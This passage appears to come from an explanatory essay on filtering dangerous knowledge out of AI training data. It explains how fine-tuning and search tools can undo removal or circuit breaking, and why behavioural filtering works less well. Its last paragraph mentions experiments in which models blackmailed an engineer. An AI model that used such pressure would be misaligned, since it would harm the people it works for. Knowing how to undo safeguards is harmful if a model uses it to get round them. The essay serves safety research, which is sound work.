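How much this weakness matters depends on what the search tool can find. O'Brien and colleagues note that if the tool can retrieve dangerous information, a person could use it without the model. That is true of single facts, but a capable model could also explain what it found, combine sources and answer follow-up questions. A company that runs its own model can screen what the search tool returns, but it can't do this for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

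A company that controls access could make use of the same weakness. It could train one model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a specialist database only for verified scientists. The company could then lock up the knowledge, log its use or withdraw it, none of which is possible with knowledge spread through the weights.

Further training can undo removal even when nobody intends harm. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, as a company might when adapting one to a new task. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models learned nothing new about dangerous biology. Early removal therefore survives harmless updates much better, provided the new text also omits the removed subject.

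That condition would be hard to meet for a model that learns continually. Suppose a developer updates a model every month on a billion tokens of recent text, and 0.2% of it is about the removed subject. Each update then contains two million tokens on that subject, about as many as it took to undo suppression in *DETER*. The model may relearn the subject more slowly from mixed text than from the concentrated text in that experiment, but it would get another two million tokens every month. The developer would have to filter the text for every update and test the model again afterwards, just as the thymus has to test each new generation of T cells.

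### Knowledge and willingness

A model that cannot explain how to make a pathogen more infectious may still attempt an answer when asked. The filtered models had lost the relevant knowledge about bone cysts but still answered with confident nonsense. If such a model finds the facts through a search, the filtering does not make it less likely to pass them on.

Filtering has also worked less well when the target is a kind of behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues found that models from an earlier project, which had filtered out toxic and otherwise harmful text, did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered ones. They suggest that precise knowledge, such as a laboratory technique, comes from a small number of documents, so removing those documents can keep a model from learning it. A tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge, and a model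 can pick it up from almost anywhere.

This would also explain why training on 4chan text made it easier for Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) to steer a model away from toxicity. Rathi and Radford add that a filtered model can recognise medicine by its unfamiliar words, but that insults consist mostly of words it has seen in harmless sentences. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments behind it differ in many other ways, and no one has yet filtered both knowledge and behaviour from the same model and compared the results.

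Image generators show a similar pattern. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that models trained without any images labelled unsafe still produced some unsafe ones, at a rate that reached 23.1% when the training images were real instead of synthetic. Changing the safety filter did not remove the problem. Later training on only safe images raised the rate in every condition, so even seemingly harmless updates can weaken this kind of safeguard.

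*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites evidence that curating pretraining data strongly affects both what models can do and what they tend to do, though it warns that the experiments are expensive and prone to error. But curation includes adding text as well as removing it, and Anthropic's experiments reduced blackmail by adding stories and documents. Blackmailing an engineer takes no specialist knowledge, so removing every page of virology from a model's training data would probably have no effect on blackmail.
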